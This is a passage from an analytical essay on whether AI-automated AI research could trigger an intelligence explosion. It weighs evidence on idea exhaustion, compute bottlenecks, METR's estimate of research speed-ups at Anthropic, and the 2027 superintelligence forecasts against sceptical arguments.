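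Parts of this programme already exist. The optimiser studies are scaling experiments, but only on small models. *AIRA_2* and MLE-bench vary the computing time available to AI agents, but they measure scores in past competitions, which cannot be converted into a growth rate of software efficiency. An experiment with random budgets, run over several months on a problem that matters to large models, would provide data much closer to what the equation requires.

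### Whether breakthroughs use up ideas

The Jones model counts researchers without regard to what they work on, so ten thousand people refining one method count as much as ten thousand trying different ones. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a serious omission. New breakthroughs, they say, combine ideas that the current method has not absorbed, so a field that converges on one method uses up the ideas needed for the next breakthrough.

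One study examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, it took the ten most distinctive words in every abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all words are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Over the same period, AI grew from 40% of computer-science papers to more than 55%. Researchers changed subfield about 919,000 times between 1990 and 2025, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

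Lu and colleagues counted ideas by treating each noun as an idea. They considered a noun established once at least ten papers had used it in each of two consecutive years, and dead after three years below that level. New ideas became more common after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that began the deep-learning boom, and again after the Transformer. Each time, the number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling and later fell below it. The fall was slight following AlexNet and sharp following the Transformer. In this account, breakthroughs first widen the range of ideas and then narrow it. Structural biology went through a similar cycle after a new kind of microscopy and after AlphaFold.

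The evidence that the cycles are getting worse is thin, because it comes mainly from comparing two of them. Lu and colleagues accept that the period since language models took off in 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. Nouns are also a crude measure, because researchers often give old words new meanings. "Attention" was an ordinary noun long before it named the central mechanism of the Transformer. Some of the rise in concentration may also reflect AI's larger share of the field. If AI papers were as varied as in 2017 but more numerous, their vocabulary would still take up more of the total.

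The study does not estimate r, but if its argument is right, both exponents would change in ways that reduce r. Crowding lowers λ, because additional researchers repeat one another's work, and a shrinking stock of unused ideas raises β. These effects could matter more for automated research than for human research, since a company might run a million copies of the same model, all with similar tendencies.

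Early comparisons suggest that AI's ideas are somewhat less varied than those of human researchers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how far apart ideas lie within a research area and found an average breadth of 0.554 for AI agents, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. Using several language models closed only part of the gap, with a breadth of 0.570.

Training can change this, at least in written proposals. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained to produce original proposals. Its coverage of seven types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943 out of 1, equivalent to about 1.4 more types in regular use. Without a training step that exposed the model to unfamiliar choices, the gain was about half as large. These scores are for written proposals and don't show whether the added variety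 would lead to more discoveries when the experiments are run.

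## Limits from experiment compute, and the forecasts that follow

The threshold of r = 1 is based on the assumption that research consists only of thinking. But machine-learning researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, and each test occupies chips. A company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before could have a long queue of untested ideas. Whether its progress would still speed up depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

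### What a hundredfold rise in labour yields

Let L be research labour, whether human or AI, K experiment compute, and F the effective research effort that they produce together. Economists often relate the three with this formula:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a team that is short of chips can compensate by designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more labour achieves little without more chips. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb–Douglas form.

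With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, research effort rises by these factors:

| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 | 100 | 2.0 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for a software intelligence explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes (σ > 1), the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. At σ = 1, labour contributes only its share of the effort, 1 − γ, so r must be above 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If they are complements (σ < 1), progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

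These conditions assume that better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers but not more experiments. If software that doubled the number of researchers also doubled the number of experiments, effort would double whatever the value of σ, and the threshold would return to 1. That could happen if a company kept testing ideas on models of a fixed capability, which take less and less compute to train, but not if it had to test them on ever larger models.

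### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that a company buys the cheapest mix of staff and chips that will get its research done. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, such a company buys more compute per employee, and it buys much more if compute can easily replace people. In symbols,

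ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

This first version gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and compute good substitutes. The second version measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used to train its main models. It gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs near-perfect complements.

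The same purchases can produce both answers. Suppose that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the main models and near-frontier experiments need 100 times as much computation, and the company buys 100 times as much experiment compute while its staff stays the same size. If compute is measured in operations, its relative price falls tenfold and its quantity rises a hundredfold, so σ is 2. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, its relative price rises tenfold and its quantity stays the same, so σ is 0.

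Operations are the better unit if small models of a fixed size can show which ideas work, but experiments are better if tests must grow along with the main models. This would be true even if every test were run at a thousandth of full size, because the tests would still grow in proportion.

Whitfill and Wu note that their estimate of σ changed when they accounted for the size of the main models, which suggests that the first version is incomplete, since the estimate should not have changed if that version were correct. But the second version depends more heavily on their weakest data. They had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly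 wrong because of it.

The first estimate is also less secure than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020. It falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The second version gave values near or below zero in every such check.

### Data that could settle the question

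Companies could replace much of the guesswork with figures from their own accounts. A better study would need research compute recorded separately from training and serving, the number and size of experiments, and the headcount and pay of research staff. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

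Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials, because the effects of inputs that grew together cannot be separated using accounts alone. A trial could vary AI labour as well as computing budgets. With equal weights, ten times as much labour on fixed compute would multiply research effort by 4.3 if σ is 2 and by 1.8 if σ is 0.5. A moderately large trial could detect that difference. Distinguishing σ = 2 from σ = 1 would be harder, because the multipliers would be 4.3 and 3.2.

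METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a similar method. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Repeating the trial with several compute budgets would show whether the better model saves as much time when compute is scarce.

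### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

Another approach is to start from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled and work backwards to how much AI must be helping the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

The first step separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the gains from better software, so the growth rates of the two add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year and hardware still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires software to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it must contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because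 both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiment compute. In the Cobb–Douglas form with equal weights, effort rises with the square root of labour, so making software gains grow two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that this help must now be about tenfold, meaning that each researcher gets ten days of work done each day. This is close to the figure of 12 from Anthropic's informal staff polls. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

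The calculation assumes that:

- METR's estimate of the pace, and of AI's share in it, is roughly right;
- training compute, experiment compute and the human workforce all kept growing at about their old rates;
- labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of 1.

Changing only the elasticity gives these results for the second step:

| Elasticity σ | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
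|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.8 | 4.6 times | 14 times |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

If experiment compute really did grow at its old rate, a doubled pace is therefore evidence against strong complements.

That condition may not hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In the paper's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 times research compute^0.45. Tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only three times as much if compute grows by the same factor. On this account, AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but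 training compute is different from the compute used for experiments.

The allowance for ideas getting harder to find is also very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose that r is 1.4, λ is 1 and software efficiency used to double every six months. After six months at twice that pace, efficiency is twice what it would otherwise have been, and the labour needed to sustain the pace has risen from 4 times the old level to about 11 times. After six months at three times the old pace, the labour needed has risen from 9 times the old level to about 65 times. The staff's own estimate of 12 therefore fits a doubling of the pace much better than a tripling, unless the faster pace began only recently.

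### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

Cotra's forecast is based on compounding speedups. If AI lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, they will build better AI sooner, which will speed them up further. What Cotra calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, reached a similar view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now speeds progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather have with no human staff than the best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

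They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | mid-2028 |
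| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the first four methods point to 2027, even though none of them models the further acceleration that automation could bring. But the methods are not independent, because several use the same staff reports or METR's estimate, and both sources are uncertain. The last method gives a later date when its runs must match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

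The group changed its forecast quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. An observation that unlikely under the model is a reason to revise the model, but also to check the observation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%.

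### Reasons to expect slower progress

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One piece of evidence comes from OpenAI, where each researcher used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7% more experiments for each doubling of token use. A shortage of experiment compute could explain this, although agents also spend tokens on improving experiments rather than running more of them.

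In his second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam argues that agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster, but that adding more of them soon stops helping with the hardest ones. The explosion models he criticises assume far larger gains from extra agents than experiments have found. In the introduction he mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents. A single success does not show how much a smaller swarm would have achieved, and a proof can be tested without training runs.

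Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving itself but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. His *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) gives three reasons. First, agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging other abilities. Second, copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for their agents. Third, human managers decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to give agents billions of dollars' worth of compute for unsupervised experiments.

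The economist Tom Cunningham compares research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick everything on the lower branches and then stop, while people work slowly but can reach higher. A company should therefore spend on agents first and return to people once the agents stop making progress. Each new model can reach another branch, so its release brings a one-time gain.

Suppose that each new model lets agents improve a program by 10% within a week, after which they find nothing more, while people add 1% a month. With three new models a year, the program improves by about 42% a year instead of 12%, ignoring compounding. Progress is much faster, but it keeps accelerating only if models arrive more often or each one finds more improvements than the last.

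The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for the model. Muon, an optimiser that people developed there, cut training time by 21%, while two improvements made with AI's help saved about 1% each. Results on METR's RE-Bench were similar, with agents ahead at first and people ahead later. But both sets of results involve older AI models. OpenAI's proofs on matrix multiplication are hard to describe as easy gains, since mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than fifty years. The model also leaves out the possibility that each human discovery creates new easy gains for agents.

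### How each side answers the other

The sceptics' best evidence is that a huge rise in AI use came with only a small rise in experiments. Those who expect an explosion can reply that better models are the goal, and that METR estimates Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before. AI could contribute by choosing better experiments as well as by running more, and the models tested on SLDBench v2 differed widely in how well they chose experiments.

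They also have an answer to Lambert's first brake, which a reader gave in a long comment on *State of play of AI progress*, an earlier Interconnects essay in which Lambert criticised *AI 2027*. The reader argued that an AI that outperforms human researchers at the whole job must, by definition, be able to handle its messy parts. *AI 2027* also allowed for the difficulty by assuming that unaided people would need about five years to get from AI that automates coding to AI that automates research. The two sides disagree about how long that step takes and how much AI shortens it.

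METR's finding, which came out after both of Naam's essays, is the strongest evidence for an explosion. It is hard to reconcile with his claim in September that there were no signs of acceleration, or with Lambert's prediction in the earlier essay that progress would not obviously speed up. Their broader argument could still be right. A doubled pace could be a jump of the kind Cunningham describes, could owe much to additional experiment compute, and is compatible with r below 1.

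Compounding is also limited by how long each cycle of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot head towards infinity within a finite time unless the length of each cycle falls rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite in a finite time. The forecasts for 2027 need only a few more cycles, so a minimum cycle time counts against the most extreme scenarios much more than against a superhuman researcher in 2027.

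### Why new data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other an early plateau. Each group's assumptions could explain away contrary evidence.

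When AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, for instance, one side attributed this to limited general intelligence and the other to poor software tools that companies would soon improve. When AI automated a larger share of research tasks, one side expected this to speed up the automation of the rest. The other replied that AI had taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress on them would only bring researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

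Toner and colleagues describe four possible paths. Automation may speed up further automation and cause an explosion in capabilities, or it may spread through the whole research process while capabilities still level off. A few tasks that AI cannot do may hold back the rest of the research. Or people may keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do. The early stages of all four can look alike, because AI does more of the work in each.

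The paths should differ more later on. After a one-time jump, Anthropic's capability index should return to roughly its old slope, whereas compounding should keep making the slope steeper even when experiment compute grows no faster than before. This test would be more convincing if both sides stated in advance what result would change their minds. It would also need research compute figures that companies do not normally publish.

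Toner and colleagues recommend collecting such indicators even though they are hard to interpret. One is the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. A steep rise would show that companies had begun to trust agents with scarce chips, which Lambert thinks unlikely.
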